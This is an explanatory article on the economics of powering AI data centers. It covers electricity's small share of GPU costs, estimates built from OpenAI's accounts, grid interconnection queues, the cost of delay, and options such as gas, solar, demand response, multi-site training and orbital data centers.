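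EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. In 2025 measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, each chip's share of the server drew up to 0.97 kW in training, which is probably somewhat high for inference. At Epoch AI's PUE and electricity price, that power costs 9.2 cents an hour, or 3.4% of the $2.74 rent.

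If the chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, it gets through 3.6 million in an hour. A million tokens then cost 76 cents, including 2.6 cents for electricity. Other speeds change both amounts in proportion:

| Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Electricity per million tokens | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1.52 | 5.1¢ | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | $0.76 | 2.6¢ | 3.4% |
| 5,000 | $0.15 | 0.5¢ | 3.4% |

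Software that doubles the speed of a GPU halves both the electricity cost and the hardware cost per token, so electricity's share of the total stays the same. GPU rent and electricity are both hourly costs, and dividing them by the same number of tokens leaves their ratio unchanged.

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running Kimi, a large language model, at different settings. On GB200 hardware, a million tokens cost about 6 cents when each user receives 64 tokens a second, and 70 cents when each receives 141. The system handles about 1,200 requests at once at the slower setting but only about 27 at the faster one, which leaves far fewer users to share the cost of the hardware.

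SemiAnalysis uses the same cost of $1.86 per chip-hour in both cases. A GB200 chip's share of a 120 kW rack is about 1.7 kW. With Epoch AI's figures for average power draw, PUE and electricity price, the chip uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour, or 6% of the hourly cost. At full power it would use 16 cents' worth, or 8.5%. Electricity's share can therefore change a little if the chips draw more power in one setting than in another, but by far less than the twelvefold difference in cost per token.

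Idle hours have a larger effect, at least for a company that owns its chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a hyperscaler $1.17 an hour, less than the $1.40 that Patel gave in March. Electricity accounts for 9.2 cents of that, and the owner pays the remaining $1.08 or so whether or not the chip is working. If the chip works only half the time and draws a quarter of its normal power when idle, each hour of useful work must cover two hours of fixed costs, or $2.16, plus 11.5 cents of electricity. At 1,000 tokens a second, the cost of a million tokens rises from 33 cents to 63 cents, while electricity's share falls from 8% to 5%.

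A company that rents a chip pays the same for an idle hour as for a busy one, and the chip's owner keeps any savings on electricity.

### Why electricity is missing from AI companies' accounts

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar, describes the company's approach to computing as "partnering rather than owning" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which generally pay for the electricity and recover the cost in the rent.

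The published figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts have no line for electricity. The technology writer Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and reported the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, credits both Zitron and the *Financial Times* with the reporting. According to Zitron, OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue" (mostly the cost of serving its models), $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. Payments to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion, about half of all spending, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6 billion for cost of revenue. Most of OpenAI's electricity costs are included in its payments to Microsoft and other cloud companies.

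The Chinese developers' disclosures have the same gap. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute. Z.ai owns and leases some equipment, but its reported figure covers only fees to outside providers. Google and Meta own large fleets of chips and pay for the power, but their AI labs use only part of those fleets, so a company-wide electricity bill would not show how much went to developing and running AI models.

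### Estimating electricity from OpenAI's accounts

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), in *AI Electricity use*, tried to work backwards from OpenAI's accounts. Quiggin rounded the cost of revenue to $8 billion and assumed that a quarter of it paid for electricity at 10 cents per kWh:

$8 billion × 0.25 ÷ $0.10 per kWh = 20 billion kWh, or 20 terawatt-hours (TWh)

This is about 0.5% of US electricity demand. Quiggin doubled that figure to cover the rest of the US generative AI industry and concluded that AI's electricity use was still modest in 2025.

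The accounts do not support the assumption of a quarter, but it can be tested against OpenAI's computing capacity. Using 20 TWh in a year takes an average of 2.3 GW. Friar gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as year-end figures. Serving alone would therefore have needed more power than OpenAI's entire fleet could draw at the end of 2025.

A better estimate starts from the fleet's capacity, which averaged about 1.1 GW in 2025 if it grew at a steady rate. With an average draw of 71%, as in Epoch AI's facility model, the fleet used about 7 TWh, or 8 TWh if Friar's figures leave out cooling and losses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference, so serving used about 4 TWh. At Quiggin's price, this would cost around $400 million, or 5% of the $7.5 billion cost of revenue. Even if every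 chip had run at full power all year, the share would be under 8%. The result is close to the 3–6% in the rental examples above, which rest on different evidence.

A commenter on Quiggin's post argued that electricity's share is "well over 50%," reasoning that serving a model involves little else. If the share were 50%, OpenAI would have needed 4.6 GW for serving, more than twice its capacity at the end of the year. Quiggin replied that the other large costs are the buildings and NVIDIA's short-lived chips. His objection is right, and it also counts against a share of 25%.

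Quiggin also doubles OpenAI's electricity use to cover the industry, which is too small an increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 28% of the compute used by five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) at the end of 2025. Scaling OpenAI's 7–8 TWh in proportion gives 25–28 TWh for all five, including research. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, which would imply 50–80 TWh worldwide. Quiggin's total for the US industry, 40 TWh, falls between these figures because the two errors partly cancel. It is a reasonable rough figure for AI's electricity use, but it does not show that electricity is a quarter of the cost of serving a model.

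### Why some sources give much larger shares

Many of the larger estimates of electricity's share count only some of the costs. For example, *Everything that is built around the chips*, from the investor newsletter Groww, calls electricity the biggest thing a data center "keeps paying for," which is true only of operating costs. The newsletter estimates that a 100 MW data center running continuously would spend $44 million to $70 million a year on electricity. In Epoch AI's model, a site of that size would cost about $850 million a year in total, so electricity would account for 5–8% of the cost.

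The same electricity bill at Epoch AI's 1 GW site can be a minor expense or the main one, depending on the costs included:

| Costs included | Yearly total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| All costs except servers and networking | about $2.7 billion | 22% |
| Operating costs only | $0.9 billion | about 66% |

The middle row roughly describes a landlord whose tenants bring their own servers, if the landlord pays for the power. Electricity's share in that row is also close to Quiggin's 25%, which would be a fair assumption for a business that did not pay for chips. The last row is similar to the situation of someone running a small AI model on a laptop, because the computer is already paid for and electricity is almost the only cost of another reply.

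Environmental studies can add to the confusion because they measure emissions instead of money. The 2025 paper by Newkirk and colleagues cites research in which electricity accounted for more than 90% of a data center's lifetime emissions. Running a chip for years produces far more emissions than making it, even though the electricity costs far less than the chip.

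## How a cheap input can delay a costly project

Even when electricity is cheap, a buyer may not be able to get enough of it, and chips that sit idle for lack of power earn nothing. A company that earns a few dollars an hour from a GPU could afford many times the usual 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a site without a grid connection cannot buy grid power at any price.

### Chips and power in fixed proportion

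Extra chips cannot make up for missing power, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Economists call this production with fixed proportions. If a site has *K* chips and *P* kilowatts of power, and each chip needs *a* kilowatts, the number of chips that can run is the smaller of two quantities:

min(*K*, *P*/*a*)

The standard data center in the 2026 study by Newkirk and colleagues has 100,000 H100s and a design load of about 131 MW, the most its power system must be able to deliver. This works out to 1.31 kW per chip, including the rest of the server, cooling on the hottest days and a 5% safety margin. If the site could get only 100 MW, about 76,000 chips could run and the other 24,000 would sit idle. One more megawatt would run another 763 chips. If each rented for $2.40 an hour, they would earn $16 million a year, while the electricity would cost about $0.7 million.

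The $16 million is the megawatt's shadow price, which is the value of what one more unit of a scarce input lets its owner produce. One more chip would be worth nothing to this site because the site could not run it. Once the site has 131 MW, another megawatt is worth nothing, and another chip with the power to run it is worth $2.40 an hour.

Dividing $2.40 by 1.31 kW gives $1.83 of compute per kilowatt-hour, about 22 times Epoch AI's grid price of 8.34 cents. That estimate is a little low, because the site draws its full 131 MW only at peaks. It averages close to 100 MW, so each kilowatt-hour it uses supports about $2.40 of compute.

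In practice, the ratio of chips to power is not completely fixed. Meta's engineers planned to slow each GPU slightly so that they could run more of them on the same power. A company that is short of power but has spare chips can do the same, so the next megawatt is worth somewhat less to it than in the example.

### Why a high bid does not buy a connection

AI companies could outbid nearly everyone for electricity at $1.83 per kWh, but American grid operators do not sell connections to the highest bidder. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that regulators decided operators should handle requests first come, first served, and nearly free of charge. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new site attached, works out which equipment would overload, and quotes the applicant a cost for upgrades. The quote is based on the cost of the equipment,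 not the value of an earlier place in the queue.

The price of the electricity itself doesn't ration it either. Regulators approve much of what customers pay, and most customers have fixed rates for months or years. In an example from Works in Progress, the 4 kWh used by a clothes dryer load can cost anywhere from slightly below zero to $20 wholesale, but a household on the average rate always pays 64 cents. Households therefore have little reason to use less when power is scarcest.

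Because a place in the queue is nearly free, developers also request connections for projects they may never build. In October 2025, data centers with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. Some developers apply before they have customers, or in several places for one project. Several economists and former regulators, writing in Utility Dive, call this mispricing. *Managing the electricity distribution connection queue in Great Britain* (Pollitt, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same first-come, first-served rule there.

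The rule made sense in the early 2000s, when the grid had plenty of spare capacity and American regulators worried that utilities would favor their own power plants over those of new competitors. Now that capacity is scarce, several proposals would put a price on it. Works in Progress suggests letting projects bid for places in a small group that gets faster studies. Forward Market Design's *Price-first interconnection for large loads* proposes that grid operators post connection prices in advance. Energy Capital Podcast's *How will data centers pay for power?* (2026) proposes an "open season," borrowed from gas pipelines, in which the operator plans an expansion and offers it to customers in a defined round.

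*Risk-Aware Allocation of Transmission Capacity for AI Data Centers* (Li, Fang and Chen, 2026) proposes the most detailed auction design. Developers would bid in rounds on many lots at once, each with a location, an amount of capacity and a stated risk of interruption. The paper proves that prices settle at a level where supply matches demand if each lot's value to a developer does not depend on which others it wins. The proof also covers developers who care only about the number of lots and value each extra one less than the last. Neither condition holds for a developer that needs two lots together and has no use for one alone, as could easily be true of a company planning a single large campus.

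An auction by itself would also not add power lines or other grid capacity. It would only move AI companies ahead of customers who value a connection less. In January 2026, PJM, which runs the largest US grid, proposed a different kind of priority, for data centers that arrange their own new generating capacity. Bloomberg's *US Power-Grid Plan Aims to Accelerate Data-Center Connections* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, the White House and 13 governors had called for an emergency auction in which technology companies would bid for electricity.

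Developers can sometimes pay to speed up work outside the queue. The data center developer QTS is paying a transmission company $55 million to finish a line to its 1 GW Iowa campus four months early, according to the trade site Energy Central. If the campus used its full capacity for those four months, the payment would add about 2 cents per kWh. At a tenth of capacity, it would add 19 cents, still far below $1.83. The $55 million is what the transmission company charged, and QTS might have been willing to pay much more.

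### Adding lost compute to the cost of power

Newkirk and colleagues expressed the value of speed as a cost that developers can compare across power sources. They modeled four ways to power a data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Two use solar panels and batteries, one with alternating current and one with direct current. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, and keeping the whole site on it saves an average of 9 cents per kWh. The other two are an ordinary grid connection and an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup.

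| Power source | Assumed wait | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 2 years | An earlier study and industry experts |
| Off-grid gas | About 4 years, or 3 in a faster case | 3 years for turbine delivery, then the last 30% of construction |
| Grid | 2.5–5 years, depending on the region | Median wait for new power plants, 2018–2023 |

The off-grid systems had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours. For each option, the study calculates a speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour:

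Σ (*C*ₜ + *O*ₜ + *L*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)^(*t* + 0.5) ÷ Σ *E*ₜ / (1 + *r*)^(*t* + 0.5)

Here *C* is capital spending on the power system in year *t*, *O* is its operating cost, *E* is the energy delivered and *r* is a discount rate of 7%. Without *L*, this is the ordinary levelized cost. *L* is the compute lost while the site waits for power:

*L* = idle hours × number of GPUs × rent per GPU-hour

The rent for an H100 chip is $2.40 an hour, based on a May 2025 index. A company that couldn't get at least that much value from an hour of its own chip's time could rent the chip out instead, so the hour is worth at least $2.40.

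At this rent, 100,000 chips earn $2.1 billion a year, so a delay soon matters more than the price of power. The next table applies the formula to West Texas, using the study's prices for solar and Texas grid power. The 3-year wait is the study's assumption for East Texas, which is on the same grid. The 5-year wait is hypothetical, and all amounts are approximate.

| Option | Power, per kWh | Lost compute, per kWh | Speed-adjusted cost |
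|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current, after 2 years | 27¢ | 43¢ | 70¢ |
| Grid, after 3 years | 5.5¢ | 68¢ | 73¢ |
| Grid, after 5 years | 5.5¢ | 125¢ | 131¢ |

Solar power costs five times as much as grid power here, yet it is still the slightly better choice if it starts a year earlier. With a three-year lead, it is much better. With only a one-year lead, slightly more expensive solar power would be the worse choice, as it is in East Texas.

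If gas plants took four years, solar with batteries on direct current had the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations nationwide, and the grid did in the rest. If they took three years, solar's share fell to 55.6%, while gas's share was 35.2% and the grid's was 9.2%. Gas does badly in the four-year case partly because gas plants usually set the wholesale price of electricity, so places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. The length of the queue alone can determine which source has the lowest speed-adjusted cost. Maine and upstate New York both have poor sun, but the grid has the lowest cost in Maine, which has the country's shortest wait, while solar does in upstate New York.

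The value of compute also affects how reliable the power should be. Raising a site's uptime from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh because the chips work for more hours. That was enough to justify the extra solar panels and batteries in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going from 99% to 99.9%, which means powering the chips through the darkest few days of the year, is worth only about a tenth as much and was not enough to justify the added equipment at any location.

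The 85% is a share of map locations, many of which are places where nobody plans a data center. It also depends on how long large electricity users wait, which the study estimated from the record for power plants because it lacked systematic data on large users. Some of the equipment for a large direct-current site is not yet on the market, which could slow solar projects. However, the study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it may be.

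### How much a year's delay really costs

The $2.1 billion figure includes a full year of lost rent on every chip, so it is too high for a delayed company that has not bought its chips yet. Newkirk and colleagues reply that their formula does not require anyone to buy chips at the start and store them. They argue that every option takes at least two years, so those years hardly affect the ranking and only the gap between opening dates matters. This is fair for the first two years, but a company that buys its chips later also avoids paying for them during the gap.

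Owning an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour by Patel's estimate, or $1.30 without electricity. If a company can put off that cost, it loses only $1.10 per GPU-hour, and a year's delay costs about $1 billion. At the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if the loss is more than $1.61 per GPU-hour. At $1.10, the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country. With the higher October 2026 rent of $2.74 and SemiAnalysis' lower ownership cost of $1.17, the loss is about $1.66, and the two options are nearly even.

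Companies cannot always choose to wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a delay ties up little of the money meant for them. But if companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates, chips could end up in warehouses, and the full rent would be lost. Conversely, if the chips arrive after the power does, opening the power plant early gains nothing.

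A company that already has its chips may be able to install them somewhere else. The study justifies its $2.40 figure partly by noting that the GPUs could earn money at another site, but if they can, they need not sit idle. Building and electricity normally cost about 31 cents per chip-hour. If another site charged twice that, the company would pay an extra 31 cents per chip-hour, or about $270 million in a year for 100,000 chips. Moving the chips is possible only if other sites have spare power, and it suits inference better than a large training run, which may need all the chips in one place.

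GPU rents could also fall before the power arrives. A solar project started now would open in late 2028, so the cost of a delay depends on rents in the years after that. At 70 cents an hour, Patel's pessimistic figure for 2027, a year's delay would cost a company that already owned its H100s about $600 million. A company that did not own them would lose nothing, because it would have no reason to buy them at that rent.

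| Situation of a company with a 100,000-chip site | Loss per GPU-hour | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought, rent of $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.1 billion |
| Chips bought, rent of $2.74 | $2.74 | $2.4 billion |
| Chips not yet bought, rent of $2.40 | $1.10 | $1.0 billion |
| Chips bought, rent falls to 70¢ | $0.70 | $0.6 billion |
| Chips moved to a site that costs twice as much | $0.31 | $0.3 billion |

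(Only the last row takes account of electricity costs. In the others, an idle site would save about 10 cents per GPU-hour.)

So far, H100 rents have risen instead of falling, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. If a B200 needs about 2 kW with cooling, as a GB200 chip does, each kilowatt-hour supports about $4.80 of compute. A site that opens in 2028 can install the best chips available then, so its power would become less valuable if demand for AI fell generally, but not necessarily if only the H100's rent fell. In the Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, which is more than the site loses from a one-year delay.

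That model also gives a much lower cost of delay. A 100 MW site with GB200s would earn nearly $200 million a month, but opening a year late reduces its value by only $543 million, less than three months of revenue, mainly because the delay moves revenue to later years instead of eliminating it. Newkirk and colleagues compare every option over the same 27 years, so a site that opens late never makes up the lost time. The Carnegie approach better fits a company that can run its site for just as long after a late start. Newkirk's higher estimate better fits a company whose chips are aging in storage, or one that would lose customers to a faster competitor.

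Even by the lower estimate, it is worth paying a lot to open sooner. Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the Carnegie site would cost $441 million, less than a one-year delay would. If the company opened a year sooner, it could pay up to about 17 cents per kWh, rather than the base price of 7.5 cents, and still come out ahead. Opening 18 months sooner would justify about 22 cents. Solar power in West Texas, at 27 cents, would be worth buying only if it let the company open more than 18 months sooner.

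Much of solar's disadvantage comes from paying a higher price for 25 years to avoid a delay that happens once. In West Texas, solar costs about $190 million a year more than grid power. If a company could pay that extra amount only until its grid connection was ready, each year of earlier operation would be worth the money in every row of the table. Owners cannot easily remove a solar plant after two years, but they can rent gas turbines and return them, or keep them as backup.

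## How data centers get power and what delays it

A developer that wants grid power for a large data center applies to the local utility, which owns the area's power lines. Engineers study whether the grid can carry the extra load, and the utility orders and installs any missing equipment. The data center takes one to three years to build, but several of the steps needed to power it can take longer, so a finished building may have to wait for electricity.

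Companies typically ask for power within two years, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kathryn Burke, a power specialist at the insurance firm Marsh, expects 50–60% of data center projects to take longer than the one or two years companies hope for.

### From the request to the first servers

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data center building | about 2 years |
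| Grid study in the PJM region | 2 years, or 1 year under a proposed process |
| Switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) | 44 weeks |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks, or about 2.5 years |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | 143 weeks, or about 2.75 years |
| New power plant, from grid request to operation | 5 years |
| New long-distance transmission line | often about 10 years |

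Most public records of grid waits cover power plants, which join a formal queue. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov gives a median of five years from grid request to commercial operation for plants that opened in 2025. These waits affect data centers too, because a region that adds power plants slowly has less electricity available for new customers.

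Data centers themselves often go through a less formal process. PJM has no queue for large users and relies on utilities to report the demand they expect. Each year, it reviews how likely the proposed projects are to go ahead (PJM, 2026).

In November 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a process that would cut its studies from two years to one. Engineers would study new power plants and large users together, and developers would have to show earlier that they had the money and were ready to build. PJM wants a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Writing for a group of corporate electricity buyers, Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined process would delay both power plants and large users. Even if the process shortens studies as PJM expects, it would not speed up the delivery of equipment.

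A large site needs its own substation, and the transformers that lower the voltage are slow to arrive. The equipment waits in the table come from a mid-2025 survey in Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. Some orders take longer. Analysts at the consultancy PwC put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years, according to *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026). Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019.

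Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University expect shortages to become acute by 2030. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, gives their results for three cases:

| Case | Transformer shortfall | Shortfall of other grid equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest growth in demand | none | about 16% |
| High growth | almost 15% | 30% |
| High growth and a trade disruption | about 25% | 36% |

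Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, and only one American mill makes the special steel that the largest ones need.

Manufacturers can sell transformers to the highest bidder, whereas grid operators don't sell connections that way. In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most. An AI company can therefore outbid utilities that need the same equipment to replace old units. Dvorkin warns that households will pay for the resulting higher prices in their electricity bills.

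Many of these waits can overlap, so a site's power date depends partly on when the developer starts each one. Suppose a site needs a two-year grid study, a transformer that takes two and a half years to arrive, and a building that takes two years. If the developer starts all three at once, the site can have power after about two and a half years. If the developer starts the study and the building together but orders the transformer only when the study ends, the site gets power after about four and a half years, and the finished building stands empty for two and a half of them.

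Ordering early is risky because the study may show that different equipment is needed, or the project may fall through. Some companies do it anyway. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before signing the agreement to supply Microsoft with their power, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). More standardized transformers would make early orders less risky, since a buyer could use them at another site.

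Overlap doesn't help much if the site needs a new long-distance line. The developer can't build one itself, and the route may cross land belonging to hundreds of people. One American line needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

A data center can sometimes start running its first servers before all the grid upgrades are finished. Osmonbekov reports that utilities may offer a provisional connection, which they can interrupt when the grid is strained. This works if the operator can tolerate the interruptions or has its own generators.

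### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most developers that build their own power supply choose natural gas. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives 18 to 24 months from order to operation for smaller simple-cycle turbines, some derived from jet engines. Large combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, take 36 to 48 months. In a handful of examples, the simple-cycle turbines cost over 50% more, and they burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

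Buyers may also have to wait for their turbines to be built. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that GE Vernova, one of the three largest turbine makers, already had orders into 2028. GE Vernova planned to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028, and Siemens more than 30 GW. Epoch AI calculates that the two companies would make more than 200 GW in total through 2030, but the big manufacturers got only 20–40% of their revenue from the United States. At those shares, 40–80 GW would go to American customers of all kinds, unless AI companies outbid buyers elsewhere.

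An off-grid site also needs spare generators, because it has no other supply when a turbine breaks down. Many developers therefore use on-site gas until the grid connection is ready, then keep the turbines as backup. xAI first rented gas turbines for its Colossus data center in Memphis. It later ran the site on grid power for most of the day and on its own generation at peak times.

xAI installed turbines in Memphis before it had permits for them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 at the site. County officials took the view that turbines staying for less than a year did not need a permit. The group estimated that they could release at least 1,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help to form smog, near neighborhoods that already had heavy industry. City tests that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they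 did not cover ozone, the main harmful gas in smog. In July the county approved a permit for 15 turbines.

Filters and catalysts can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, but not the carbon dioxide. A gas plant typically emits 0.4 to 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so supplying a 1 GW campus with 7.1 billion kWh a year would emit about 3 million tonnes annually.

Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they turn it into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they release very little nitrogen oxide. They can also arrive much sooner. In 2025 Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, promised to deliver within 90 days enough fuel cells to power an entire Oracle data center. Fuel cells generally cost more per kilowatt than a large gas plant, and the cells wear out after about five years. Bloom planned to reach a manufacturing capacity of 2 GW a year by the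 end of 2026, about a tenth of GE Vernova's planned turbine output.

All these options need a gas supply. A site far from a large pipeline may have to wait for a new one, which needs permits and construction.

### Solar panels with batteries

Off-grid solar could start supplying power in about two years. The 27 cents per kWh that Newkirk and colleagues calculated for West Texas is for a system without gas backup, which needs enough panels and batteries to get through most periods of low sunlight. A site with gas generators for those periods could use fewer panels and batteries. Epoch AI cites a study that found the American Southwest alone has room for more than 1,000 GW of data centers running on off-grid solar with some gas backup.

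Solar needs far more land than gas. Each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs 5 GW of panels for each gigawatt of power it uses. A 1 GW data center would therefore need about 150 square kilometers of panels, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The United States installed about 40 GW of solar panels in 2024, enough for about 8 GW of data centers if every panel went to them. Epoch AI says factories can make enough panels, and that permits, installation and grid connections are the main reasons solar is slow to build. An off-grid site needs no grid connection, but when Epoch AI wrote, it knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center running mainly on solar power.

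### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as hot summer afternoons. The rest of the time, much of that capacity sits idle. A data center that cuts its power use in those few hours can draw on the idle capacity without adding to the peak.

Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity, equal to 22 hours at full power. Epoch AI explains that the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours, averaging around a quarter of the load. If the data centers gave up 1%, the grid could supply 126 GW.

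Reducing demand at peak times costs far less than waiting for power. For the 100,000-GPU site whose chips earn $2.1 billion a year, losing 0.25% of the work costs about $5 million a year, while a one-year delay can cost $1 billion or more. An operator can draw less from the grid by pausing a training run, sending requests to another region, or switching to batteries. Google has agreed to reduce its demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee.

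The 76 GW figure is less certain than the low cost. It describes spare capacity across large regions, but the substation serving a particular site, or the line leading to that substation, can still be full. Epoch AI also doubts that anyone can predict how such a new practice would work at close to 100 GW. Grid operators would need to trust dozens of companies to cut their demand on the hottest days, when a company's failure to do so could cause a blackout.

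Cuts in demand also have to be gradual and coordinated, because when a lot of demand disappears at once, power plants are suddenly producing too much. On July 22, 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the power lines. PJM calls it the largest such event in its history and reports that it affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM has proposed rules that would require data centers to stay connected through small disturbances.

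### Training across several sites

A company that can't find several gigawatts in one place could spread a training run over many smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW design with 23 data centers linked by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. Each would sit beside an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300–800 MW of spare capacity.

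Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training text. The sites then combine their gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. All the copies must receive the same update before the next batch begins. Training is practical only if this exchange takes much less time than the calculation between exchanges.

Epoch AI tests the design with a model of 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose details are public. Training takes 100 days and about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Light in fiber needs 5 microseconds per kilometer, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. Sending the gradients takes longer:

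72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6,000 trillion bits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Each exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the calculation time. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most 105 days. The network would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

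Developers have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Epoch AI also deliberately chose a hard case. Much of the compute for a new model now goes to generating text for it to learn from, and that work is easier to divide among sites.

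The power supply is the weaker part of the design. One of the largest plants on the list, in Maryland, runs only during peak demand, so it produces 2% of what it could over a year. A data center beside it would have to cut its own use at those times because the grid needs the plant's power. Epoch AI also reports that grid connection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and all 23 sites are larger than that. Spreading out a training run makes it easier to find power but doesn't by itself shorten the wait for each connection. It also adds links that can fail and requires permits for cable across many states. Epoch AI expects companies to use single campuses where they can and to spread out mostly for projects above 10 GW.

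### Data centers in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no grid connection. Google plans to test AI chips on two prototype satellites in early 2027, and SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

A 120 kW rack on a satellite would need roughly 300 square meters of solar panels at 30% efficiency, because sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1.36 kW per square meter. It would also need more than 100 square meters of radiators, because in a vacuum heat can leave the satellite only as radiation.

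Whether data centers in orbit could be profitable depends largely on launch prices. If the satellites weigh 10 kg per kilowatt of computing, 1 GW weighs 10,000 tonnes and costs $15 billion to launch at $1,500 per kilogram. Spread over the life of the servers at Epoch AI's rate, that is about $3.6 billion a year, more than the $2.4 billion a year that buildings and electricity cost on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks is possible by the mid-2030s, the launch would cost about $0.5 billion a year, though the satellites themselves would be an additional cost.

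Orbital data centers would also be hard to repair. Patel estimates that technicians remove around 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs. Losing that share would be serious in orbit, where nobody can plug a GPU back in. Training would need very fast links between satellites flying close together. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to relieve a power shortage in the next few years, though they might add capacity later if launches become much cheaper.

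### Who pays for grid upgrades

Utilities normally recover the cost of new lines and substations from their customers over several decades. If they spread that cost across all customers, households pay part of the cost of connecting a data center. If the data center closes early or never opens, the remaining customers pay even more. Osmonbekov reports that utilities are therefore asking developers for more money up front.

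In 2025 Ohio regulators required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests for power from the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the earlier requests had come from developers who were unsure of their projects.

Data centers can also raise other customers' bills through the wholesale market. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027, the most a temporary cap allowed. Even at that price, the auction fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM needs for a reliable supply, according to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026).

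For a customer that needs 1 GW at peak, the increase adds about $110 million a year, just over 1% of the yearly cost of a 1 GW AI data center. The total cost of PJM's auction rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. That increase is about $210 for each of the region's 67 million people, though businesses pay much of it. PJM describes large users such as data centers as the only major source of growth in demand, but the cost also rose because old plants closed and PJM now counts less of some plants' capacity as reliable.

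Households nationally paid an average of 18.19 cents per kWh in the first eight months of 2026, up from 17.03 cents a year earlier, according to official figures that Dunlop cites. That adds about $120 a year for a household using 29 kWh a day. Dunlop blames the increase on the shortage of grid equipment, but the average price also reflects fuel prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old lines, so it can't show how much data centers added.

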